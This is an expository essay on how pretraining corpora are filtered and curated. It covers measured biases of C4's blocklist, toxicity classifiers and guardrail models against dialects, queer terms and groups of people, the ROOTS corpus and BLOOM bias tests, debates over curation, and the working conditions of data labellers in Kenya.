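Curators filter text for much the same reason OpenAI filtered images, but they usually start with more material and know less about it. The April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl alone contains 1.1 billion English pages. No team can read that much, so developers rely on word lists, lists of banned sites, toxicity classifiers and quality filters, often together.

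Software can check web addresses against a list of banned sites without reading the pages themselves. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) used a list that schools rely on to control internet access. Its adult section has about 3.7 million entries, and its maintainer updates it two or three times a week. It also covers some social networks because their users can post adult material, so deleting everything on the list also removes harmless posts.

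A quality filter keeps pages that resemble a reference set such as Wikipedia. It does not test for harm, though developers often expect it to also remove abuse.

### What C4's blocklist removed

The best-documented blocklist is the one used to filter the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, a training dataset for the language models T5 and Switch Transformer. C4 starts from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot and leaves out lines that do not end in a punctuation mark, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English. It also leaves out every page containing a word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where a mistaken match only makes a user type a few more letters, instead of removing a whole page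 as it does in C4.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus with and without the blocklist and measured its size in tokens (here, words and punctuation marks).

| Version | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages before cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| All filters | 365 million | 156 billion |

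The blocklist removed 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the text. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones 427, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a sample of 50 deleted pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual, and several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sample was therefore material the list was meant to catch, though the sample was small.

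The differences between dialects were larger. The blocklist removed an estimated 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English. These estimates come from a model that infers dialect from vocabulary. It was trained on tweets, so it may misjudge web pages, and the blocklist may include some of the words it uses to identify a dialect.

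Only 0.07% of the pages in the finished corpus, or about 255,000, were in African American English. If the blocklist removed 42% of these pages, there were about 440,000 before it ran, or 0.11% of the total. The blocklist therefore worsened a serious shortage that already existed.

The blocklist also missed prejudice expressed without offensive words. Among the positive and negative words that appeared in the same paragraph as "Jewish", 73.2% were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". A question-answering model built on T5 showed the same preference when it had to choose which of two people was, for example, a bad driver. Dodge and colleagues did not show that the text caused the model's preference. They found a smaller gap in C4's *New York Times* articles and none in its Al Jazeera articles, so the choice of sources affects this kind of bias in a way that a word list can't. They recommend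 against using blocklists on web text.

### Why classifiers mark dialect and reclaimed slurs as toxic

A classifier can take a whole sentence into account, but it learns what counts as toxic from people's labels. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used dataset of about 25,000 tweets. Its creators had found the tweets by searching for terms from Hatebase, an online database of hate speech, and paid workers had labelled 77% of them "offensive". The more a tweet's vocabulary resembled African American English, the more likely it was to have that label (a correlation of 0.42).

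A classifier trained on these labels wrongly marked 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for African American English, at 94.3% versus 87.5%. The workers had evidently labelled most of the tweets in African American English offensive, and the classifier's output matched their labels, so its overall accuracy did not reflect the high error rate on inoffensive tweets.

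*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of tweets. The bias also appears in Perspective, a public classifier from Alphabet that developers have used to filter training data. Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, though speakers of African American English understand both as harmless.

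Part of the problem is what the people labelling the text know, and part is who they are. Sap and colleagues asked workers, three-quarters of them white, whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. With no other information, workers answered "yes" 42.5% of the time. When the instructions named the dialect and asked workers to consider what it suggested about the author's race, this fell to 33.1%, though some workers may just have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), white annotators and liberal ones rated tweets in African American English as more racist than merely vulgar tweets, while Black annotators and conservative ones did not.

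Filters also make mistakes with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves in friendship or pride. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes an earlier test in which four systems correctly passed only about 18–40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. This is probably because training data contain many examples of swearing for emphasis but few of slurs used with affection. *SLAyiNG* (2025) reports the same problem in the classifier that filtered Dolma, the corpus behind the OLMo models. Among examples of queer slang, the classifier gave the highest toxicity scores to those with reclaimed slurs.

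Adversarial training can reduce these errors by penalising a classifier for relying on features that reveal the dialect. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020), this method substantially reduced false alarms on African American English, with little loss in the detection of hate speech.

Larger models also help, at least in English. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems on sentences that resemble hate but are harmless, such as quotations that condemn it, and on hateful sentences without slurs or swearing. These are the English results for four of them:

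| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard (7 billion parameters) | 60.7% | 0.7% |

The sentences are deliberately difficult, so error rates on ordinary web pages would be lower. PolyGuard's numbers also depend on its threshold. A fairer comparison is how often a system scores a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. The toxicity classifier scored 0.52, Qwen3Guard 0.84 and PolyGuard 0.87. Native speakers reached 0.99 on a comparable measure. Both larger models scored only 0.54 on Hindi written in Latin letters, so replacing a word list with either one helps much less there.

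### Seven filters tested on named people

These studies mostly concern social media posts. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested how filters affect the web pages that language models learn from. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from an August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. Software found people's names and matched them to Wikidata, a public database that records gender and place of birth. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people. The researchers then measured the share of mentions that each of seven filters removed. Their "post-colonial" category covers people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans.

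| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (classifier) | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
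| Quality filter, OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The blocklist removed sentences naming Western women nearly twice as often as those naming Western men. Because it removed so little overall, women's share of all mentions fell only from 21.5% to 21.2%. The effect on a real corpus could be larger, because C4's makers deleted whole pages, while in this test a name was lost only if it shared a sentence with a listed word.

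Some of the difference comes from the subject matter. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the blocklists and classifiers removed, though it was not in the top five before filtering. Other removals look accidental. The blocklist's five most frequent matches included "dick", which is also a man's first name, and the slur list's included "married to".

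The choice of filter also determines what kind of harmful text is removed. Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649 sentences, and profanity-check flagged 2,155, including only 35.8% of those that Dolma's classifier flagged.

Quality filters removed far more text than the other filters, and they removed text about men more often than text about women. They also removed fewer of the sentences that a word list or classifier had flagged as harmful than random deletion of the same amount of text would have. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences but 90.5% of the flagged ones. The filter based on OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of the flagged ones, which raised the flagged share of the corpus by about a quarter.

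### Filters compared with guardrail models and human readers

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) extended this work to words for gender and nationality, such as "transgender" or "Mexican". It compared four filters with three guardrail models, which developers use to check a chatbot's prompts and answers after release. Its main results come from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the filters flagged.

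| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT (classifier) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The 76.8% for C4's blocklist is a share of the sentences about transgender people that at least one filter had already flagged, not of all sentences about them. Suppose filters flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about one group, and the blocklist flags 8 of those 10 (80%). If filters flag 100 of 1,000 sentences about another group, and the blocklist flags 50 of those 100 (50%), the blocklist removes far more text about the second group despite the lower rate. The table therefore shows which systems react to flagged sentences about each group, not how much of the web's text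 about transgender people a filter removes. The guardrail results are more informative because those models did not help select the sentences, but the sentences are still an unusual sample.

The same caution applies to the most striking result, for mentions of Central Americans. C4's blocklist flagged 99.3% of these sentences, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama-Guard 95.9%, while the slur list flagged 0.2%. Stranisci and colleagues give no examples and do not explain the result. A rate of 0.2% implies at least 400 sentences, so a few odd cases can't explain it. C4's blocklist consists mostly of sexual terms, and the two guardrail models also judged nearly all the sentences unsafe, so the most likely source is pornography or advertisements for sex. The United Nations scheme they used counts Mexico as part of Central America, and pornographic sites often label women by nationality. If this explanation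 is right, the text itself demeans Central Americans, and removing it may do them more good than harm. Sentences repeated across many pages could also have inflated the high rates.

The systems often disagreed. Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often two systems agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard scored 0.60 with each other, but Llama-Guard scored only 0.34 and 0.30 with them. C4's blocklist scored about 0.50 with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, while the other three filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail. On this measure, a simple word list came closer to two models with billions of parameters than either classifier did.

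All four filters also passed 2,948 sentences that MD-Judge classed as toxic or demeaning to a group, about 1% of the sentences that no filter flagged. No one checked them all by hand, so some are probably misclassified.

Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails flagged. They would have kept one that described a film's African American drag queen as a stand-in for the activist Sylvia Rivera, and another, flagged by Dolma's classifier, that explained how doctors examine warts.

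The researchers deliberately chose more sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the 88.5% figure does not estimate how often filters are wrong in general. The two students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but because both usually chose to keep a sentence, chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement, and their kappa was 0.46. Advertisements for sex work were especially divisive. In 41 cases an annotator chose removal because the text treated sex workers as commodities, and in 22 cases an annotator chose to keep a sentence because deleting it would make sex workers invisible. Two students cannot settle such questions for the people described, but their answers suggest that many borderline deletions are unnecessary.

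### Exclusion by CLIP-filtering

A filter can exclude groups even when it isn't meant to remove harmful content. The DataComp project, an academic benchmark, used CLIP as LAION did, keeping the 30% of image-text pairs whose picture and caption matched best. Hong, Kohno and colleagues repeated this step on 12.8 million pairs in *Who's in and who's out?* (2024). Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity terms. English captions passed 48% of the time, more often than captions in any other language, and pairs from non-Western countries' web domains passed less often than pairs from Western ones.

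They also ran face-analysis software on 100,000 of the pictures and studied about 11,000 that showed a single face. Pictures of men outnumbered pictures of women by 42.1% before filtering and 63.9% afterwards, so men's share rose from about 59% to 62%. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", because the filter removes a larger share of a group that is already scarce. But girls and women under 20 passed the filter more often than boys and men of the same age, and under a second method of estimating race, pictures of Black people passed more often than those of white people.

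The software's guesses about gender and race are unreliable, and the study does not show that CLIP rejects pictures *because* of who is in them, since some groups may appear more often on websites with poor captions. Either way, a model would be trained on fewer pictures of these groups if it used the filtered data.

### The case for crude filters

The most obvious advantage of crude filters is speed. If a guardrail model took a tenth of a second per page, one processor would need about 457 days to check the 395 million pages screened with C4's blocklist. Looking up words in a list takes a tiny fraction of that time, and checking a web address takes even less.

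Word lists also make filtering reproducible. Anyone who applies the same list to the same pages will delete the same text, which is how Dodge and colleagues could measure what C4 had lost. Filtering with an online classifier may not stay reproducible, because it depends on the service remaining available. Perspective API will close after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that the developers of Google's Gemini and Gopher, among other models, used Perspective, and outsiders will not be able to rerun that filtering after the service closes.

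These filters remove a lot of what curators want to remove. Nearly a third of the pages that C4's blocklist deleted were in clusters of largely sexual content, and some of the rest must have contained abuse.

These advantages matter less for dialects and groups that are already rare, because they lose more harmless pages and those pages are harder to replace. A sensible compromise is to use the word list to select pages and a slower model to determine which to delete. C4's blocklist flagged only 30 million pages, which the guardrail in the example above could check in about 35 days. This would keep many harmless pages, but it would miss abuse that uses no listed words, and the slower model would also need to be tested for bias. Raising a classifier's threshold is a worse solution because, as Sabadin and colleagues point out, it also lets through more abuse aimed at the people the change was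 meant to help.

### What developers disclose

Few developers publish enough for anyone to check such choices. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that disclosure had declined after a period of greater openness. They classed the reports on ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, as mentioning no filtering of harmful pretraining data. Other reports refer only to the company's own safety policy. Google's report on Gemma mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" without specifying which ones or how much data they removed.

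*Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, describes its filtering rule much more specifically. The model's developers trained a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each. The weakness of this rule is that it removes the same share of documents regardless of how many are toxic. If 2% of the documents in a language are toxic, at least three-fifths of those removed are harmless, and if 10% are toxic, at least half of the toxic documents remain.

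Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filtering for quality in far more detail than filtering for harm. The company selected high-quality pages from a pool of 97 billion. When it applied a standard set of quality rules to its curated web pages on mathematics, code and science, it found that the rules would have removed 80–88% of the text in each subject. It therefore sorted pages by subject first and designed separate filters for each. The report covers harm filtering only in general terms, in a single paragraph on sexual content and personal data.

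Reflection AI's test for technical text would work just as well for text written by or for minority groups. A developer could collect pages in African American English or health advice for gay readers, run the planned filters over them and publish the share of pages each filter deletes.

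## Choosing and documenting sources: the ROOTS corpus and the ethical argument

Curators who filter a web crawl start with text that nobody selected. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) instead recommended deciding what belongs in a dataset, then collecting and documenting it. Their paper is the best-known statement of the ethical case for curation, which rests on several separate arguments that support different remedies.

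### The ethical arguments

One argument is that people who posted on a forum or uploaded a holiday photo did not consent to help train a commercial product, and some of the material degrades the people in it, such as ImageNet's voyeuristic pictures of women. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) lists consent among the values that should govern language data, meaning that individuals and communities should control whether public resources include their language. Consent is a strong reason to leave out private or intimate material but a poor guide to hateful text, because the author is the one who could consent and the text usually degrades someone else. Threats would be no less harmful if everyone who wrote them had agreed to their use. A right to have material removed protects both authors and subjects, but people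 can use it only if they can find out what the data contain.

Bender and colleagues also argue that web text over-represents people who are already dominant. Younger people and people in developed countries use the internet more. OpenAI built the training set for its model GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of US Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Harassment also makes some groups less welcome on large sites. Bender and colleagues cite cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but not the accounts that sent the threats. Crawlers find pages through links, so they are more likely to miss small communities, such as the blogs where some older people discuss age discrimination. Filters then remove some of the text that crawlers do collect, as C4's blocklist did with pages in African American English.

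The evidence for these steps is good. Bender and colleagues go further and conclude that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the training data than in the population. This is less certain because they infer it from who takes part online rather than from a count of the views. Their argument also supports adding text more than deleting it, because deleting slurs does not add text by the people who are missing.

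The accountability argument is that nobody can answer for a dataset too large to document. Bender and colleagues call the backlog of undocumented data "documentation debt" and recommend setting a budget for documentation, then collecting only as much data as it covers. Secrecy seems to be a bigger obstacle than size. Outsiders documented C4 and LAION-400M in detail because both were public, but they cannot do the same for the images used to train DALL·E 2. Developers had already trained models on both public datasets before these audits, which is a good reason to document a dataset before releasing it.

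The remaining argument is that the harm falls on people who had no say. Bender and colleagues point out that the risks and benefits of language models go to different people. They ask whether it is fair for residents of the Maldives, which rising seas threaten, to suffer the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody builds similar ones for Dhivehi, their language. The same reasoning applies to a defendant with a skewed risk score or a woman whose picture is in a training set. The argument would hold even if models did more good than harm overall, because the people who gain do not compensate those who lose. But it is about who should make decisions about data, and is little help in deciding which texts to remove.

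### How language communities chose the sources

BigScience, a year-long research workshop that began in May 2021, made the fullest attempt to act on these arguments. More than 1,000 researchers from 60 countries wrote an ethical charter, built a corpus called ROOTS and used it to train BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. ROOTS contains 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues explain in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) that the choice of languages depended mainly on which communities took part, because the project wanted people who could judge the text.

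The workshop held hackathons with groups such as Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, and LatinX in AI. Participants added 252 sources they knew to a shared catalogue and described each one. Each category of language had at least 21 sources. Participants also proposed 456 websites to make the data more geographically diverse, and others collected Arabic datasets.

The project extracted the text of its chosen websites from 18 snapshots of Common Crawl instead of crawling the sites itself. It obtained text for 539 of the 614 sites and, after further cleaning, kept only the 147 that still had at least 2 megabytes. The size rule saved work, but it excluded small sites, which may include the kind of community that Bender and colleagues feared crawlers would miss.

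People also checked what the cleaning software did. The project built a tool that showed each step's effect on sample documents, and native speakers helped to adjust the steps for each source. In one case, a step meant to remove menus and advertisements deleted lines that appeared on many pages of a site. The tool revealed that it was deleting news articles, because the site had changed its addresses and Common Crawl had saved the same articles more than once. When the team removed duplicate addresses before running this step, the site's dataset grew from 7 megabytes to 134. An automatic count of deleted text would have shown a large loss, but not that it was a mistake.

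### Filters set by native speakers

Participants chose the sources for 62% of ROOTS. The other 38% came from OSCAR, a ready-made collection of web text based on the February 2021 snapshot of Common Crawl. Laurençon and colleagues give two reasons for including OSCAR. Other large models relied on web crawls, so omitting web-crawl data would have made BLOOM hard to compare with them. The chosen sources also fell about a third short of the text needed to make the best use of the available computing time.

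The project used OSCAR text only in the 13 languages for which native speakers had set the filters. Each filter measured one property of a page and removed it if the value was too high or too low:

- repeated characters or words
- special characters, which suggest leftover code
- common grammatical words, which are scarce on pages written to attract search engines
- flagged words
- perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model rates the text
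- length.

Native speakers looked at sample pages and chose the thresholds. They also wrote the lists of flagged words, with instructions to target pornographic spam rather than sexual vocabulary in general, and to avoid removing harmless pages even if some spam got through. C4's makers had instead applied one English list to every page.

The filters removed 5.2% of documents in Basque, 17.2% in English and 48.8% in Bengali. These differences could come from the quality of the pages or from how strict the speakers were, and the percentages alone are not enough to separate the two. None of the filters checked for hatred or violence, so an abusive page written in ordinary sentences could pass all of them.

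Web crawls supplied more than 38% of the finished corpus, because the chosen websites also came from Common Crawl and much of the Chinese text came from WuDao, another web collection. Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with the project's commitment to consent, since it is "next to impossible" to identify everyone who wrote a crawled page. They also acknowledge that relying on medium and large digital sources still over-represents privileged voices.

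Communities can only choose from what exists in digital form, and for many languages there is very little. English makes up 30% of ROOTS, while the Niger-Congo languages, which include Swahili and Yoruba, make up 0.03% (0.48 of 1,584 gigabytes). *BLOOM*, the 2022 paper on the model trained on ROOTS, reports translation scores, out of 100, of 45.0 from English to French, 20.5 from English to Swahili and 2.6 from English to Yoruba. A specialised translation system also scored only 2.2 on Yoruba, so the language is difficult for other systems too.

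### What people can find out about ROOTS

ROOTS is much better documented than most training data. Laurençon and colleagues describe its 498 component datasets and publish the filtering code and the thresholds for each language. They even report a bug that limited the corpus's programming code to files under one family of licences.

*The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) describes a search engine for the whole corpus. Anyone can enter a name or phrase and see passages of up to 128 words, which are too short to reassemble the corpus from. The tool hides personal details such as email addresses, and users can flag passages that violate their privacy or copyright.

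Jernite and colleagues proposed a permanent organisation in which rights holders, data hosts and developers would decide together how to use language data, but BigScience put only part of this plan into practice. According to Piktus and colleagues, the project's governance structure operated only while the workshop lasted, though future work with the same data hosts could use the flags that users submit to honour removal requests. Someone who finds their address in ROOTS can therefore report it, but has no assurance that anyone will act, and deleting the address would not change BLOOM.

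### Whether BLOOM is less biased

BLOOM's developers tested the model with CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences such as "Women can't drive" and "Men can't drive". They asked it which sentence was more likely or realistic. BLOOM chose the stereotype 49.8% of the time in English and 50.6% in French, where 50% indicates no overall preference. For religion, the figures were 53.8% and 53.0%. The developers concluded that the results suggested little bias, but warned that the test covers only two of the model's languages and a limited range of situations. A model that guessed would also score near 50%, and BLOOM performed close to chance on several other tasks when given a question without worked examples.

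Other researchers compared the probabilities that models assign to the sentences, which does not require a model to understand a question. Marchiori Manerba, Stańczak and colleagues (2023), in *Social Bias Probing*, report such scores for two small versions of BLOOM on CrowS-Pairs and on StereoSet, a similar test. They also built a test of their own, SoFA, which joins each of about 11,000 stereotypes to many different identities and measures how much the model's perplexity varies between them:

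$$\text{SoFA}=\operatorname{mean}_{s}\,\operatorname{var}_{i}\left[\log_{10}\frac{\text{PPL}(i+s)}{\text{PPL}(i)}\right]$$

Here $s$ is a stereotype, $i$ is an identity such as "Catholics", and PPL is perplexity. Dividing by the perplexity of the identity alone corrects for rare words. The researchers calculate this for religion, gender, disability and nationality, then average the four. A model that treated every identity alike would score 0.

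| Model | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | SoFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 560 million parameters | 58.9% | 57.9% | 2.325 |
| BLOOM, 3 billion | 61.7% | 61.1% | 0.330 |
| GPT-2, base | 58.5% | 60.4% | 0.361 |
| GPT-2, medium | 63.3% | 62.9% | 0.350 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 70.0% | 63.4% | 0.374 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 71.3% | 64.8% | 0.387 |

On the first two tests, BLOOM prefers stereotypes about as often as GPT-2, which was trained on web pages linked from Reddit, and less often than Llama 2. On SoFA, the smaller BLOOM is the most biased of the ten models tested and the larger one is the second least biased. Both were trained on the same corpus, so something besides the data evidently affects the scores. This may be because SoFA counts any variation between identities, including erratic variation that favours no group consistently.

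In *ROBBIE*, Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023) had models continue prompts that mention different groups. For each model, they calculated the percentage of groups for which they could not rule out a rate of toxic or disparaging text above the model's overall rate. BLOOM scored 62–65%, GPT-2 66–69% and Meta's OPT 79–83%. Much of the difference between BLOOM and OPT may come from how the researchers sampled the text, because the first Llama model scored 67% with BLOOM's sampling settings and 76% with OPT's. The measure also compares each model with its own average, so a model that produced toxic text about every group at the same high rate would do well. On HELM, a broad set of English tests, the full-size BLOOM was among the best models for fairness, average for bias and slightly more toxic than average.

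A small check by Piktus and colleagues gives the best clue that sources matter. In earlier research, 66% of GPT-3's continuations of "Two Muslims walked into" mentioned violence. Piktus and colleagues sampled ten continuations from BLOOM, and four mentioned guns or death. Ten samples are too few to show that the models differ, since BLOOM's true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 12% and 74%. But they also searched ROOTS for "Two Muslims" and found many passages about violence or terrorism in OSCAR, and more varied passages in Wikipedia, academic papers and the chosen websites.

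There is only weak evidence that choosing sources made BLOOM less biased. Its small versions did slightly better than GPT-2 on some tests, but the models also differ in size, language and design. A proper test would train two otherwise identical models, one on the chosen sources and one on the web crawl. BigScience had one large model to train and did not run this comparison. *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* (2024) used this kind of design for a different question, training five single-language models and one multilingual model from scratch.

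### LeCun, Gebru and the limits of better data

In June 2020, two researchers disagreed in public about how much improving training data can achieve. Researchers at Duke University had released PULSE, software that generates a sharp face to match a blurred one, and it turned a pixelated picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that the system made everyone look white because its training pictures mostly showed white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, then co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, replied that biased datasets do not account for all the harms of machine learning.

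LeCun's explanation of the faces was probably at least partly right, and PULSE's makers also suspected the training pictures. But many different faces can match the same blurred picture, and the software returned one without any warning that it was largely invented. Better data would have changed which people it misrepresented. LeCun later added that bias matters far more in a deployed product than in a research paper, so engineers should take more care than researchers. Critics replied that engineers build products from models and datasets that researchers release, as happened with ImageNet and LAION.

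The earlier cases mostly support Gebru's view. A system that always returns the most likely answer exaggerates the skew in its data, and even with accurate police records, it would still be unclear whether officers should patrol according to a forecast. Curation is still worthwhile, and Gebru co-wrote the paper that recommends it, but a clean dataset is not enough to show that a system is fair.

### Objections to careful curation

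A common objection to filtering is that a model should know the world as it is, including its violence. A model that has never encountered racist abuse may fail to recognise it, and historians, moderators and doctors need systems that can discuss terrible things accurately. Some experiments have also found that looser filters can improve a model. These are good reasons not to delete whole subjects, but weaker reasons to use an unselected crawl, because the web does not represent the world accurately. For example, surveys cited by Bender and colleagues found that between 9% and 15% of Wikipedia's editors are women, so its editors are not a representative sample of humanity. Curators can keep accounts of violence while leaving out thousands of copies of the same abuse.

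Another objection is that small corpora make weaker models. BigScience accepted this when it added OSCAR. BLOOM still fell behind several models of its time on HELM, including OPT, though it matched or beat OPT on a separate set of English tasks when each prompt included one worked example. Weaker performance is a real disadvantage for projects that want to compete with the largest models, so the advice to "collect only what you can document" is hard for them to follow.

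However, developers already discard much of the text they collect, especially when they use quality filters. The amount of text matters less to this dispute than the criteria for keeping it, and selecting for quality alone does not seem to reduce bias. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a model trained on heavily filtered web text that showed similar bias to other base models and produced toxic text at a similar rate to Llama and Mistral, but was worse at identifying toxic comments. A developer who wants less bias has to select text for that purpose and test whether it worked.

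The hardest objection to answer is that curators impose their own values. BigScience's researchers were volunteers with an interest in AI, and Jernite and colleagues acknowledge that the volunteers represented only a small part of the world's cultures. Their stated values can also conflict, because they give priority to local values in local decisions but also prohibit discrimination. If a community's respected newspapers routinely insult gay people, a curator has to choose between following local values and prohibiting discrimination.

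This objection has become a political dispute in the United States. In July 2025, President Trump signed "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an order requiring agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models should avoid, and cited an image generator that had changed the race of historical figures. A month earlier, Elon Musk had said that his company xAI would use its model Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", correct the errors and train a new model on the result. Critics of the order and of Musk say that a few people are deciding what counts as true, which is also Trump's and Musk's complaint about other developers.

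Supporters of curation usually reply that no choice is neutral. Piktus and colleagues say this of any corpus, and Bender and colleagues argue that a definition of inappropriate sexual language, for example, will fit some people's views and conflict with others'. This is correct, but it does not justify any particular choice, and Musk could make the same argument. A better reply is that curators can make their choices open to challenge. Anyone can read ROOTS's word lists and thresholds, search the text and argue that a Bengali speaker set a limit badly. The American order moves slightly in this direction because it lets a company comply by disclosing material such as its system prompt and test results, but it does not require the company to publish its training data.

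### Historical texts

In the United States, copyright has expired on books published before 1931, so developers can use them without permission or payment. ROOTS includes text from Project Gutenberg, an online library of such books. But these books contain the prejudices of their time, including claims about race and the abilities of women that their authors presented as science. Few women, colonised people or poor people could publish then, so old books are more biased towards dominant groups than the web is.

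Bender and colleagues warn of "value-lock", in which a model preserves older and less inclusive views while society moves on. Training on a large share of historical text would make this worse. They suggest oral histories as one way to balance the colonial views in written sources, though collecting and transcribing them costs far more than downloading books.

A word list would handle this material badly. Frederick Douglass's account of his enslavement quotes the slurs that slaveholders used, so a list like C4's could delete it while keeping a politely worded defence of slavery. Removing all old books would also remove the texts that show how people justified slavery. A more promising approach is to limit the weight of old texts in training and to attach a date and source to each text, so that a model can learn to associate an opinion with its period. Neither step guarantees that the model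 won't present an old opinion as current when a user asks a general question.

### The people who label violent text

Curation can also harm the people who label the data, because classifiers learn to recognise violence from examples that someone has read and labelled. In January 2023, TIME magazine reported that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to label descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide. Sama's workers in Kenya took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI wanted the labels for a classifier that would detect such text in ChatGPT's output and could help remove it from later training data. Workers told TIME that they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and one described recurring visions after reading a graphic scene. Sama said the number of passages was 70 and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour. Sama ended the contract early,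 in February 2022.

Decent pay would have been affordable. At $2 an hour and 150 to 250 passages per shift, a label costs 7 to 12 cents in wages. At $20 an hour, it would cost 72 cents to $1.20. At that rate, 100,000 labels would cost at most $120,000, which is little compared with the cost of training a large model. Slower work and proper psychological care would raise the cost, but probably not enough to make the labels unaffordable.

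Workers have since organised and gone to court. Moderators for Meta, TikTok and ChatGPT were demanding that the companies acknowledge the harm (Hellerstein, 2023, *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*). Thirty former moderators later sued Meta and Sama's Kenyan company for 3.6 billion shillings, or about $28 million (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). Most of the legal action concerns moderating social media, not labelling training data, but the same company did both and the material is similar.

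Conditions have not improved much for many workers. *AI Is African Intelligence* (Koebler, 2026) reported in March that Kenyans were still doing underpaid work for AI training, moderation and sex chatbots, and that a Data Labelers Association was campaigning for change. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in November that Sama had told its creditors it was closing down and selling its assets because of lawsuits. Workers may now find it harder to collect compensation from Sama, and it may matter more whether courts hold its clients responsible. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reported later that month that the dispute with Meta was continuing.

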